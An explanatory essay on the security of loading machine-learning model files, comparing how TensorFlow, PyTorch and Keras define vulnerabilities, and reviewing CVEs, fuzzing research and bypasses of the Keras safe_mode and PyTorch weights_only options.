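# Whether loading a model file should count as running untrusted code

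## What happens when a model file is loaded

A trained machine-learning model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. To share the model, its maker saves the weights in a model file, often with a description of how to compute with them. Software called a runtime, such as TensorFlow, ONNX Runtime or llama.cpp, opens the file and does the computing. Many people who use models never train one from scratch. They download model files that other people made, often from public websites called model hubs. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), one popular hub, the Hugging Face Hub, hosts more than 2.1 million models.

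On an open hub, many uploaders are strangers to the people who download their work. An untrusted model is a model file whose maker or origin the user has no good reason to trust, though it may be harmless. A crafted model is a file that somebody built or altered on purpose to make the loading software misbehave. The danger is to the computer, because an attacker could use the file to steal data, hijack a program or crash a server. Tampering with the weights so that a model gives wrong answers is a separate problem, which needs separate defences.

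### What a model file can contain

The simplest model files hold only weights, stored as arrays of numbers called tensors, each with a name, a number type and a shape. Safetensors is the best-known format of this kind. Hugging Face, the company that runs the hub, created it so that people could share weights in a file that could not execute code. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a simple layout, with a text header of at most 100 megabytes followed by the raw numbers, and reports that safetensors is now the default format on the hub.

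Weights do nothing until a program supplies the model's structure. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* that the user still has to get the architecture, any custom layers and the code that prepares the input from somewhere, so a weights-only file moves part of the trust to those sources.

Other files also store the structure, usually as a computation graph, which lists operations (such as multiplying two tensors) and the connections between them. TensorFlow's format, SavedModel, is a directory that contains such a graph and the weights. TensorFlow's *Using the SavedModel format* describes the contents as "a complete TensorFlow program", although SavedModel stores no Python code. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format for moving models between frameworks, also stores a graph and weights, and the graph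 can use only a limited set of predefined operators.

PyTorch, another widely used framework, saves a model as a ZIP archive called a checkpoint. In the layout that PyTorch documents, each block of tensor data has its own file, and one further file holds the saved object as a pickle, Python's general-purpose format for writing objects to disk. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on scanning such files, describes a pickle as a sequence of executable opcodes, or instructions. Python has to carry out these instructions to get the object back.

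Keras is a higher-level library that works closely with TensorFlow. Its .keras format is a ZIP archive built around a plain-text JSON configuration. The configuration names the model's layers and their settings, and the loader looks up each name and creates the matching Python object. Most of that code is already in the user's installed libraries, but whoever made the file chooses which parts of it to call and with what arguments. A Lambda layer, however, wraps an arbitrary Python function, and Keras can save that function's compiled code in the file itself.

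GGUF is the single-file binary format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers. It holds weights, vocabulary and descriptive metadata. The specification from ggml, the library underneath llama.cpp, mentions a computation graph only as a future extension, so for now the runtime has to implement every architecture itself. A GGUF file can still contain something like a small program, because it can include a chat template written in Jinja, a template language with loops and conditions. The template puts input into the layout that a conversational model expects.

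### From the first bytes to a running model

The details of loading differ between formats, but the order of steps is similar. The runtime first reads a header that describes the rest of the file. According to Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing*, the first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the header's length. The header then gives each tensor's number type, its shape, and the positions where its data begin and end. In the example there, one tensor from the language model GPT-2 has 768 numbers of four bytes each, so its start and end positions are 3,072 bytes apart (768 × 4).

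The sizes and positions in a model file are consistent if the program that wrote the file recorded them correctly. But whoever makes a file can put any figures in it, so the loader must either use them unchecked or confirm that the sizes match one another and that every position falls inside the file. A GGUF file gives the number of tensors and metadata entries, the length of every string and array, and, for each tensor, the number of dimensions, the dimensions themselves and an offset into the data.

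Next the loader allocates memory, reserving a block large enough for the incoming data. (Safetensors and GGUF also let a runtime map the file straight from disk, which avoids some copying.) An inflated size can use up the machine's memory at this step. PyTorch's *Safetensors* gives this as the reason for the 100-megabyte limit on the header. Making a program crash, hang or run out of memory, without taking it over, is called a denial of service.

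Once memory is allocated, the loader builds the model by assembling the graph, creating the Keras layers one by one, or following the pickle's instructions. Inference happens only after that, when someone feeds in data and the runtime computes an answer.

A malicious pickle runs its code during loading, but a malicious SavedModel's graph may do nothing harmful until someone runs it. A check that covers only loading will miss the second kind of attack, so Digregorio and colleagues (2026) propose monitoring what a model does to the host computer during loading, inference and training.

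### Three ways a file can cause harm

The most direct way for a model file to run code is for its format to carry code that the loader executes. Python's documentation change *Warn more strongly and clearly about pickle security* (2019) added the statement that pickle "is not secure" and a warning that malicious data can execute arbitrary code while Python is reading it. Lambda layers had the same effect in older versions of Keras. For *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer added such a layer to an existing model file, and their code ran as soon as Keras loaded it. This required no bug in Keras, which was working as its developers intended.

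A file with no Python code in it can also do harm if its format offers operations powerful enough to act like code. TensorFlow's graph operations include reading a file, writing a file and listing the contents of a directory. HiddenLayer built one SavedModel that returned the contents of a text file as its output, and another that wrote a new file to disk when run. Writing files can lead to running code, since an attacker can overwrite a script and wait for something to execute it. *My model is malware to you* (2025) later examined TensorFlow's operations systematically and assembled an attack from their hidden capabilities. TensorFlow's developers tell users to assume that a process loading an untrusted graph "effectively executes arbitrary code".

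Embedded code and powerful operations are features the format allows by design. A loader bug, by contrast, is a programming error that lets a model file do what the format's designers never intended. The most feared result is memory corruption, in which a program writes outside the memory it owns or uses memory it has already released. Much of the code that reads model files, including ggml's, is written in languages such as C and C++, which do not prevent this by themselves.

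A false size in the header can make a badly written loader write past the end of the memory it reserved. Suppose somebody alters the GPT-2 tensor's header so that the start and end positions are 4,096 bytes apart, while the shape still gives 768 numbers. A loader that reserves memory according to the shape but copies data according to the positions would reserve 3,072 bytes and copy 4,096. The last 1,024 bytes would overwrite whatever the program was keeping after the reserved block. The loader could prevent this by comparing the size of the data with the size of the block before copying.

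An out-of-bounds write very often crashes the program. But the neighbouring memory may hold data that controls what the program does next, such as the address of the next function to call. Replacing that data with bytes the attacker chose can give the attacker control of the whole process. Modern operating systems make this last step difficult, and many out-of-bounds writes never lead to more than a crash. Much of the argument over crashes from crafted models is about how much weight to give to what a bug might have allowed.

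Some loader bugs do not corrupt memory. *Machine Learning Bug Bonanza* (2024), by the security company JFrog, describes how MLeap, a library for deploying models, unpacked zipped SavedModels without checking whether the file names inside pointed outside the intended folder. A crafted archive could therefore overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. Researchers found in 2025 that a Keras configuration naming the wrong components could lead to code execution, even in a mode that Keras presented as safe.

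### Policies, catalogue numbers and sandboxes

Whether a behaviour is a designed capability or a bug depends on what the developers intended to guarantee. They write this down in a security policy, usually a file named SECURITY.md, which defines what the project counts as a vulnerability and explains how to report one. The policy thereby sets the project's security boundary, which the developers promise an attacker cannot cross. TensorFlow, for instance, counts a problem as a vulnerability only when it arises in a use that its policy describes as safe. The same programming error can therefore be a vulnerability in one project but not in another.

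A public catalogue outside the projects lists known software vulnerabilities. Each entry, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), has a unique number, such as CVE-2024-3660, so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. Many companies use the catalogue to decide what to update. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign the numbers. A CNA may be separate from the software's developers and may disagree with them.

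Many entries also have a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). HiddenLayer's *Deserialization of untrusted data leading to arbitrary code execution* (2024), an advisory about a TensorFlow add-on library, gives a base score of 7.8 and the ratings behind it. Half of the ratings describe how hard the attack is. It happens locally, on the machine where the victim opens the file. It is not complex and requires no account or privileges, but a user must load the model. The other ratings describe the damage, which is high for confidentiality, integrity and availability and stays within the component under attack. If the flaw could only cause a crash, which affects availability alone, the standard formula would give 5.5. The base score measures how bad a flaw would be if somebody used it, but not how likely that is or whether the behaviour was a flaw in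 the first place.

A sandbox is an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, that limits what a program can reach if an attacker takes it over. Without one, a hijacked runtime can usually do anything the user who started it can, including reading private documents and opening network connections. A sandbox limits the attacker to whatever is inside it, but training data or passwords in the same sandbox as a malicious model remain exposed, and sandboxes themselves have bugs.

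In 2024, Google and the CERT Coordination Center disagreed over how to treat the Lambda layer in older versions of Keras. Google, which develops TensorFlow, considered that there was no vulnerability because TensorFlow's documentation already covered the issue. The Center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, still published a CVE in *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models* (2024), to give users a reason to move to a version with a protective default. It contrasted the documentation's explicit policy with what users may well assume, which is that a model loaded with a library they trust will only compute a prediction. JFrog took the opposite position on pickle, arguing that a library that runs code from a pickle needs no CVE because there is nothing to fix.

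Loader bugs make the disagreement harder to settle. An out-of-bounds write is unintended, but how much it helps an attacker depends on the format. If the format already lets files run code, an attacker gains little by also corrupting memory, and the developers can reasonably question whether the bug crosses a security boundary. If the format is only supposed to hold numbers, the same bug can let an attacker run code that the format was not meant to allow. Each project that loads files from strangers therefore has to decide whether harm from a model file, through either a designed capability or a loader bug, is a defect in the runtime that the developers owe it to users to fix, or a risk that users accepted by loading the file.

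## TensorFlow: an untrusted model is untrusted code

TensorFlow's developers treat nearly all harm from a model file as a risk the user accepted. Their security policy is based on the fact that a model is a computation graph, which TensorFlow executes as a program. They therefore consider using an untrusted model "equivalent to running untrusted code" and recommend a sandbox for people who need to do it.

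TensorFlow's developers have regarded models as programs for years, but they have changed which bugs they count as vulnerabilities. Under an earlier version of the policy, they counted almost any crash, and they published 370 advisories in 2021 and 2022. They have since narrowed the definition to exclude memory bugs that only a crafted model can trigger.

### The current policy

Memory corruption in an operation now counts as a security issue only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". This means an attacker must be able to exploit the bug while the system runs a model that comes from an honest maker and is good enough for real use. The attacker controls only the model's input, such as a photo uploaded to a website that classifies images.

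For memory corruption bugs, TensorFlow's developers ask reporters for a working exploit against one of the models that Alphabet, Google's parent company, publishes on TensorFlow Hub. A short script that crashes TensorFlow would not be enough. They also ask who could use the bug and what that person would gain.

The rest of the policy sets out which uses of TensorFlow are safe, and therefore which problems can qualify as vulnerabilities. Under the policy, loading an untrusted graph or checkpoint is unsafe. A TensorFlow checkpoint holds the values of a model's variables but not the graph, and the policy describes its danger as depending on the graph or code that uses it. For example, if a program stores a file path in one of these variables and later writes to that path, whoever supplies the checkpoint can choose which file the program overwrites, even if the program contains no malicious code.

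TensorFlow's developers list eight input data formats that they consider safe to accept from strangers: PNG, BMP, GIF, WAV, RAW, RAW_PADDED, CSV and PROTO. They chose these formats based on the security history of the libraries that read them, and they recommend a sandbox for everything else, including JPEG and video. "Safe" here means that the developers are responsible for bugs in reading the format. Such bugs do occur, and TensorFlow has published advisories about its handling of PNG, BMP and GIF files.

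Servers need more care because they may run graphs for people who do not trust each other. TensorFlow's built-in server, which lets several machines share a computation, has no authorisation system and sends its messages unencrypted. It executes any graph it receives, so anybody who can reach it over the network can run code on the machine. The developers intend it for internal use only.

A company might also run models from several customers on one machine. The policy warns that each customer can run code inside the service, and makes the company responsible for keeping customers apart. If one customer's model crashes the server, the developers do not count that as a vulnerability either. They point out that a model can exhaust a machine's resources in many ways, and operators can protect themselves with usage limits and programs that restart a broken server.

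The developers warn less strongly about compilation, which turns a graph into faster machine code. They say that compiling a model through the recommended entry points "should be safe", and they advise caution only with some testing and debugging tools. A bug that a crafted model triggers during ordinary compilation might therefore still count as a vulnerability, although the general rule about untrusted models implies that it would not.

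### FileWriter and MatMul

TensorFlow's earlier policy gave users much the same advice. It described models as programs and warned that TensorFlow "itself is not a sandbox", since a graph can read and write files, use the network and start other processes. Its general rule was to always run untrusted models inside a sandbox, and it suggested nsjail, a Google tool that isolates programs on Linux.

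The two versions define a vulnerability differently. Under the earlier one, the developers asked whether an operation had done something outside its specification. If a malicious graph used FileWriter to write a file, that was not a vulnerability, because FileWriter is meant to write files. But it was a vulnerability if a graph could use MatMul, which multiplies two matrices, to execute arbitrary code, because nothing in the definition of matrix multiplication allows that.

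The developers applied the same test to crashes. The operation tf.tile builds a large tensor by repeating a small one, and a graph can easily use it in a way that requires more memory than the machine has. If TensorFlow responded with an error message, it had behaved correctly, and if a larger system failed as a result, the problem was in that system. But TensorFlow was never supposed to access memory it did not own "or to terminate in an unclean way", and the developers counted any bug that made it do either as a vulnerability.

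This rule distinguished designed capabilities from programming errors. A user who loaded a stranger's model accepted the risk of everything TensorFlow's operations could do by design, but the developers still took responsibility for errors that let the operations do anything else. Under the current policy, the user also accepts the risk of those errors.

The change probably came between March 2023 and April 2024. A copy of TensorFlow's policy from November 2019 has the earlier wording. In March 2023 the developers were still publishing advisories about divisions by zero and similar crashes, which fit the earlier rule. By 16 April 2024 the CERT Coordination Center was quoting the newer wording in its note on Keras.

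The developers do not explain in the new policy why they rewrote it, but one passage shows their current reasoning. TensorFlow skips some checks on tensor shapes in eager mode, which runs each operation immediately. The developers consider the effect on security small because an attacker would need control of the model to benefit, and they regard that control as already equivalent to code execution.

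### The advisory record

The earlier rule produced a very long list. The table below compares the numbered advisories on TensorFlow's own list with the yearly CVE counts from stack.watch's *Google Tensorflow*, a page that tracks published vulnerabilities.

| Year | Advisories on TensorFlow's list | CVEs counted by stack.watch |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | no figure |
| 2019 | 2 | 7 |
| 2020 | 34 | 35 |
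| 2021 | 200 | 201 |
| 2022 | 170 | 164 |
| 2023 | 20 | 22 |
| 2024 | none | 1 |
| 2025 | none | 2 |

The Blade Team at the Chinese company Tencent reported all of the 2018 problems. The number of reports rose quickly from 2020 as other groups, especially the AIVul Team at the security company Qihoo 360 and researchers at Baidu, began to test TensorFlow systematically. TensorFlow's own developers also found many bugs. A large share of the titles describe fairly undramatic failures, such as a division by zero or a "CHECK fail", in which TensorFlow shuts down because an internal test has failed.

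CVE-2022-23565 is typical of the milder entries. A SavedModel's graph includes definitions of operations, and each definition lists the operation's attributes, such as the type of number it accepts. According to *CVE-2022-23565* (2022) in OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, an attacker could edit a SavedModel on disk to duplicate some of these attribute records. The duplicates made an internal check fail, which stopped TensorFlow, but the attacker could not steal data or run code this way.

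Even so, the bug received a CVE with a medium severity score of 6.5. TensorFlow's developers had found it themselves, and they promised a fix in version 2.8.0 and in three older versions they still supported. Under the current policy, they would not have to treat it as a security problem, because it affects only people who load an untrusted model.

Other bugs from the same period were much more serious. ManageEngine's *CVE-2022-23561* describes a flaw in TensorFlow Lite, the version of TensorFlow for phones and other small devices. A crafted model could make it write past the end of an array and damage the records the memory allocator uses to track free memory. Under certain conditions, the attacker could then write to any location in the program's memory. The earlier rule put this flaw and the duplicated attributes in the same category, although this flaw had a severity score of 8.8 and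 the duplicated attributes had a score of 6.5.

### How researchers found so many

*IvySyn* explains how a small team could fill so much of the list. The paper, by Christou, Jin and colleagues, presents a tool that automatically finds crashes in TensorFlow and PyTorch by fuzzing, which means feeding software large numbers of strange inputs and watching for failures.

Both frameworks have layers. A user normally writes Python, but the heavy computation happens in pieces of C or C++ code called kernels, each of which carries out an operation such as a matrix multiplication. Earlier tools fuzzed the Python layer, where the type of an argument is often unclear, so an expert had to describe by hand what each function would accept. Kernels declare their types explicitly. Christou and colleagues therefore started at the bottom, in four steps:

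1. IvySyn finds the kernels in the framework's source code and attaches testing code to them.
2. It runs the tests that the framework's developers have already written, until one of them calls a kernel in a realistic setting.
3. It calls that kernel repeatedly with altered arguments of the right type, such as tensors with extreme values, tensors with odd dimensions and empty lists.
4. When a kernel crashes, it works back up through the layers and writes a short Python program that causes the same crash.

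The last step matters because a crash deep inside a kernel is of little use to an attacker if no public function can pass the harmful values to that kernel.

The researchers fuzzed 1,159 kernels (412 in TensorFlow and 747 in PyTorch) and found crashes in 184. IvySyn wrote working Python programs for 135 of these in less than three seconds in total. The frameworks' developers confirmed and fixed 61 previously unknown vulnerabilities and assigned 39 CVEs. TensorFlow's list credits Neophytos Christou, the paper's first author, with more than 30 of its 2022 advisories.

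The paper also contains unusually good evidence on how dangerous these crashes were. Of the 86 Python programs that crashed TensorFlow, 56 triggered a deliberate shutdown after a failed internal check, and four triggered an arithmetic error. The other 26 caused invalid memory accesses, but 18 of those were attempts to use a null pointer, which normally leads to nothing worse than a crash. In the remaining eight, about 9% of the total, an attacker might have been able to read or change memory. PyTorch does not shut itself down in the same way, and a larger share of its crashes, 19 of 49, were serious.

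Of the 39 CVEs, 22 were for deliberate shutdowns. These are arguably the opposite of memory corruption, since the program stops before anything worse can happen, but they still counted as vulnerabilities because TensorFlow had terminated uncleanly.

The study does not show how many of the bugs an attacker could have used against a real product. Christou and colleagues assume an attacker who sends crafted requests to a service built on TensorFlow, such as IBM's Watson Discovery. But IvySyn's programs call TensorFlow's functions directly from Python, and anyone who can run Python on a machine does not need a bug in TensorFlow. To harm a real service, an attacker would have to pass the same values to the kernel through the service's own model. The researchers did not try to automate that step, which the current policy requires anyone reporting a vulnerability to demonstrate.

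### After March 2023

New CVE entries then almost stopped. The CVE listing *TensorFlow* shows 20 on 24 March 2023, one more three days later, and only three after that. One of those three is the Keras flaw that the CERT Coordination Center published in 2024 against Google's wishes.

Neither of the other two marks a return to the earlier practice. CVE-2023-33976 is a crash in a function called upper_bound. The developers fixed it on 30 May 2023, but the catalogue entry appeared only in July 2024, after analysts at Safety CLI, a company that tracks flaws in Python packages, noticed a security fix in TensorFlow's release notes and investigated. The second, NVD's *CVE-2026-2492* (2026), came from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports. It concerns the folders where TensorFlow looks for a supporting library and involves no crafted model.

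Reports of crashes did not stop, however. On the page huntr's *tensorflow / tensorflow*, a bug-bounty site lists what happened to reports that outsiders submitted there. In February 2022 it paid $75 for one about insecure temporary files, which also received a CVE. In February 2024 it marked a report of a null-pointer crash in split_v as "informative", with no CVE. It did the same in April 2024 with a crash in max_pool3d that occurs when one setting is too large. TensorFlow had published advisories in 2021 about crashes in both of these operations. (The site's decisions may not always be those of TensorFlow's developers, who now direct reporters to Google's own form.)

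The fall in the count is therefore weak evidence that TensorFlow has become safer. Years of fuzzing must have removed many of the easy bugs, and some research teams may have moved on to other work. But the change in the rules would have been enough by itself to end most of the reports. IvySyn could produce dozens of crash programs, but an exploit against one of Alphabet's published models takes skilled work and may well be impossible for most of the bugs on the list.

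It is also hard to show that users lost much protection. RadicalNotion.AI's *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* counts 432 CVEs for TensorFlow since 2019, and none appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. This is weak evidence, because attacks on machine-learning systems can go unnoticed. An attacker who can get somebody to load a malicious SavedModel would also have little reason to exploit a memory bug, because the format offers easier methods.

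### How far the equivalence goes

The current policy is based on the reasoning that whoever supplies a graph can already do anything the TensorFlow process can do, so a memory bug gives that person no new capability.

Strong evidence supports the first step. HiddenLayer had already built SavedModels that read and wrote files, and *My model is malware to you* went much further with an attack called TensorAbuse. Its authors searched TensorFlow 2.15.0 for functions that can persist inside a saved model and found 1,083. They used a language model to help classify what these functions can do, such as access files and send messages over a network. They needed only 20 of the functions to build four complete attacks. One leaked files, one exposed the user's IP address, one ran arbitrary code, and one opened a shell, which lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine.

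These attacks all used legitimate operations, so fixing memory bugs would not have prevented them. The researchers tested their models against the checks on Hugging Face and TensorFlow Hub and against a scanner called ModelScan, and none detected any of the attacks. TensorFlow's developers also say in their policy that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious models.

The second step holds for a person who loads a stranger's SavedModel on an ordinary, unrestricted computer. It is particularly convincing for crashes, because a graph can loop forever or request an enormous amount of memory without exploiting any bug. An attacker who exploits CVE-2022-23565 by duplicating attribute records therefore gains almost nothing. But the argument assumes that the attacker can use TensorFlow's powerful operations, which is not true in several situations.

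A service that accepts models from strangers but permits only a short list of harmless operations depends on the distinction between FileWriter and MatMul. Its allowlist might include matrix multiplication and exclude everything that touches files or the network. An attacker would then have no intended feature to exploit, and a memory bug in a permitted operation could be the only way to take over the process.

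In the earlier policy, TensorFlow's developers described allowlists as a common solution that is "possible in theory", but still recommended a sandbox. Their caution looks justified, because the TensorAbuse results suggest that it is hard to know what every operation can do, and the advisory list includes memory errors in ordinary operations, such as several that average or pool numbers. Anyone who relied on an allowlist alone in 2021 would have been exposed to dozens of bugs that nobody had found yet. That is a good reason not to depend on allowlists, but fixing memory bugs in common operations would make allowlists more dependable.

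A similar problem affects software that reads a graph without running it, for example to convert it to another format. The graph's operations never execute, so it doesn't matter what they can do. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-752* describes a set of bugs from 2022 that an altered SavedModel could trigger while TensorFlow was converting the model's graph into a form that a compiler can use. The most likely result would be a crash, but in some circumstances TensorFlow could read or write outside the memory it had reserved. An attacker could therefore exploit such a bug through a file that the user only meant to inspect.

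A memory bug matters less to people who follow the policy's advice and use a sandbox. They have already assumed that the model may be hostile, and a good sandbox should contain an attacker who has full control of the process. A memory bug can still matter, because it can widen the attacker's access to the operating system. A sandbox limits the requests that a program can make to the operating system, and TensorFlow's operations produce only certain kinds of requests. An attacker who uses a memory bug to run machine code can attempt any request, which makes it easier to find a weakness in the sandbox. Memory bugs also matter when models from several customers share one process inside the sandbox, because one customer's model might read another's data directly from memory.

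The current policy is supposed to protect non-malicious models that receive malicious input, but CVE-2023-25661 shows how hard the test of a "production-grade" model can be to apply. GitLab's *CVE-2023-25661* (2023) describes a model with a single Convolution3DTranspose layer that works normally on the inputs it expects but crashes TensorFlow when one dimension of the input is zero. NVD's *CVE-2023-25661 Detail* describes this layer as very common in modern neural networks, so many real services may have been vulnerable.

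But a reporter would now be expected to find a production model that lets such an input through, not just a one-layer demonstration. Most companies keep their models private, so neither the reporter nor TensorFlow's developers can check them. The lack of an exploit against Alphabet's published models does not show that all the others are safe.

The equivalence argument is weakest for checkpoints. The earlier policy gave the example of a service that fixes the graph and lets outsiders submit only variable values, perhaps to compare how well different people have trained the same model. Even without any bug, if the graph contains a branch that depends on one of the variables, and one side of the branch does something unsafe, whoever supplies the checkpoint can choose that side. The developers advised anyone running such a service to audit the graph carefully and also use a sandbox.

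If the operator audits the graph and finds only arithmetic, an outsider who submits a checkpoint is supplying only numbers. A memory bug in the code that reads checkpoints could then let the outsider do things they couldn't do before. TensorFlow has listed bugs in this code, including an out-of-bounds read in 2018 and missing validation during checkpoint loading in 2021. The current policy nevertheless excludes untrusted checkpoints along with untrusted models, although it also describes their risk as depending on the graph. The claim that a model is a program does not justify excluding checkpoints when the graph is known to be safe, though the developers may have practical reasons for not defending this code against strangers.

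## Keras and PyTorch: loading modes that promise safety

TensorFlow's developers do not call any way of loading a stranger's SavedModel safe. Keras and PyTorch also have formats that can carry Python code, and PyTorch's developers describe models as programs in almost the same words as TensorFlow's. But Keras's safe_mode option and PyTorch's weights_only option make the loader refuse the most dangerous content.

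An option like this changes what users can reasonably complain about. When safe mode is off, Keras is designed to run code from a Lambda layer. If the same code runs while safe mode is on, that is a bug, even if every function involved did what its programmer intended. Developers can therefore believe that models are code and still have a bug to fix. In 2025, Google's security team and Keras's developers disagreed about whether such a bug is a vulnerability.

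### What the two modes block

JFrog's *Is TensorFlow Keras “Safe Mode” Actually Safe?* (2025) explains that Keras's developers introduced safe_mode in version 2.13 to deal with Lambda layers and turned it on by default. The loader rebuilds other layers as usual but stops with an error if it finds a Lambda layer with Python code stored inside it. Users still have to supply the code for any custom layer, and they have to turn safe mode off to load a model that contains stored Lambda code, even if the model is trustworthy.

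Keras' documentation page *Whole model saving & loading* defines the option as "whether to disallow unsafe lambda deserialization". (Deserialization means rebuilding objects from a file.) It adds that loading can trigger arbitrary code execution when the option is off. The definition covers only Lambda layers, but most readers would infer from the addition that code cannot run when the option is on. Several of the flaws that researchers found later involved no stored Lambda code, so they contradicted that inference, though arguably not the definition itself.

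PyTorch's weights_only option is stricter. When it is on, PyTorch reads a checkpoint's pickle with a restricted loader that rebuilds only tensors and simple values, such as numbers, and does not import anything else. As with safetensors, the user has to get the code that defines the model separately and decide whether to trust it.

For years, PyTorch users had to ask for this protection. It became the default in version 2.6, which came out in 2025.

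### An exception to PyTorch's own policy

PyTorch's *Security Policy*, as shipped with version 2.6.0, says that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running untrusted ones is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends a sandbox and advises people who share models to distribute the weights and the Python code separately. It also says that "none of the topics under Using Pytorch Securely are considered vulnerabilities of Pytorch".

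There are four of these topics:

- untrusted models
- untrusted inputs during training and prediction
- the privacy of training data
- PyTorch's features for spreading work over several machines, which let anybody with access to the network run code

Taken literally, PyTorch's list excludes more than TensorFlow's policy does. It covers untrusted inputs, whereas TensorFlow's developers still accept reports of memory corruption caused by malicious input to a benign model. But PyTorch's advice on untrusted inputs is mostly about filtering them and resisting prompt injection, so it is unclear whether its developers would reject a report of a serious memory bug of this kind.

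The list also seems to exclude failures of weights_only, because the developers discuss the option under untrusted models. But there they call weights_only "secure to our knowledge", while warning that it has a larger attack surface than safetensors. They also tell users never to load an untrusted checkpoint with the option off, so readers have good reason to think that loading one with it on is acceptable.

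The security researcher Ji'an Zhou reported CVE-2025-32434, a way for a crafted model to run code even with PyTorch's weights_only option on. His report appears as *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) in the GitHub Advisory Database, a public collection of security notices about open-source software. He pointed out that PyTorch's documentation treated the option as safe, and that people used it because they knew the alternative was unsafe.

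PyTorch's developers published his report as an advisory and fixed the flaw in version 2.6.0, though they could have replied that models are programs. The advisory has a critical severity rating and lists every release from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected. It does not explain how the attack worked.

A second case, from January 2026, is more comparable to TensorFlow. Zhou found that the restricted loader didn't properly check some of a pickle's instructions. It also didn't check that the number of elements a file declared for a block of data matched the data actually there, the same kind of mismatch as in the altered GPT-2 header described earlier. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), a crafted checkpoint could corrupt memory and might then run code. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-24747, with a severity score of 8.8, and the developers fixed it in version 2.10.0.

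TensorFlow's developers would not count an equivalent memory bug in loading a SavedModel as a vulnerability. But their argument fails for a PyTorch checkpoint loaded with `weights_only`, because that mode is supposed to limit the attacker to supplying data. This makes it much harder for PyTorch's developers to dismiss a memory bug.

Other people also rely on the promise. Bandit, a tool that searches Python code for security mistakes, flags unsafe uses of PyTorch's loading function. Its documentation, *B614*, lists weights_only as one of two "safe alternatives". A programmer who follows that suggestion may never see the qualifier "to our knowledge". Fixes can also take a long time to reach users. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases, bookworm and trixie, as vulnerable to the memory bug.

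### Four reports about Keras

Before 2025, safe_mode had no CVEs, but it did have at least one hole. In their 2025 study of model loading, Digregorio and colleagues found that somebody had told huntr in February 2024 about a rarely used type of weights file that Keras would load with pickle enabled. The report appears to have failed on the site. Keras's developers changed the code in January 2025 without an advisory or a CVE.

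The first official record was CVE-2025-1550, which Google assigned as the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA). A crafted configuration could name almost any Python function on the victim's machine as though it were a layer, and Keras would import and call it during loading. Keras 3.9 limited imports to a short list of trusted modules, most of them part of Keras itself.

A crafted model could still call functions inside Keras. In March 2025, about a week after version 3.9 came out, JFrog showed that such a model could use the download function to save a file of the attacker's choice elsewhere on the computer. An attacker could use this to replace a file that controls who may log in. The flaw became CVE-2025-8747. In its entry in CVE (2025), Google called it a "safe mode bypass vulnerability", which implies that an attacker should not be able to get around safe mode.

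Digregorio and colleagues had independently found the same weakness and used it to turn safe mode off. Their crafted model did this by calling an internal Keras function, and the loader then accepted malicious Lambda code from the same file. Google again assigned the identifier, CVE-2025-9906. Keras's developers fixed both flaws in version 3.11.0 by making the loader accept only objects of a type meant for saved models and block several internal functions by name.

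The fourth flaw, CVE-2025-9905, was easy to exploit. Keras can still load models in an older format, HDF5, but it ignored safe_mode for those files. Even if a user explicitly asked for safe mode, loading such a file could run any Python code it contained, without warning.

The documentation did mention that the option applied only to the newer format. The reporter acknowledged this in GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) and called the behaviour "somehow intentional", but argued that it gave users a false sense of security. He had asked several colleagues, all security researchers, what they would expect to happen, and none expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. This was a very small and informal test, but ordinary users can hardly be blamed for misreading the option if specialists did too.

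Google's security team closed the report as "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It later told Digregorio and colleagues that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary" any more because the option was not reliable enough. The team said its panel had changed its mind while considering the previous report, and conceded that safe_mode was "maybe a poor name". In an exchange about one of the Keras reports, it also gave the more general reason that "a truly safe_mode in Python for this isn't really possible".

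Google's team added that it did not speak for Keras's developers, who might disagree. The developers did see things differently, and in version 3.11.3 they extended safe mode to the old HDF5 format, including the restrictions they had added after the earlier reports. This went further than the reporter's suggestion of an error message for anyone who tried to use safe mode with an HDF5 file. Google, as the CNA, then assigned the flaw a CVE, although it had declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability when it assessed the report.

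Keras's developers handled another bypass similarly that summer. The Keras layer that wraps a PyTorch model loaded that model with weights_only off, so a crafted Keras file could pass safe mode and send a malicious pickle to PyTorch's unrestricted loader. According to the timeline in HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* (2025), the company reported the problem on 30 July 2025, and the developers published a fix two weeks later and agreed to a CVE on 25 August.

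### What has happened since

In the current documentation, the Keras developers define safe_mode in the same words as before Google's statement, and they do not warn that Google's security team no longer regards it as a boundary. They also still describe it as applying only to the newer format, although they extended it to HDF5 files in 2025.

Researchers have continued to report ways around safe mode, and the reports still receive CVEs. The most revealing is CVE-2026-1462, which involves TFSMLayer, a Keras layer that loads a TensorFlow SavedModel for use in a larger Keras model. In version 3.13.0, a crafted .keras file could point this layer to an attacker's SavedModel, and Keras would load that SavedModel even with safe mode on. The attacker's code would then run when someone used the model to make a prediction.

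Loading the same SavedModel directly would not have led to a TensorFlow CVE, but the Keras user had loaded a different kind of file with a protective option on. In CVE's *Safe Mode Bypass in keras-team/keras* (2026), huntr, the CNA, said the flaw "bypasses the security guarantees of safe_mode". That is a much stronger description of the option than Google's team was willing to give the year before.

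Keras's release notes for version 3.13.2 list the fix under security, and TFSMLayer now won't load a SavedModel unless the user turns safe mode off. Red Hat, which includes Keras in its OpenShift AI products, rated the flaw "Important" and released its own updates. It told customers it had no workaround to recommend, so updating was the only good option for people who needed to keep using Keras on untrusted files.

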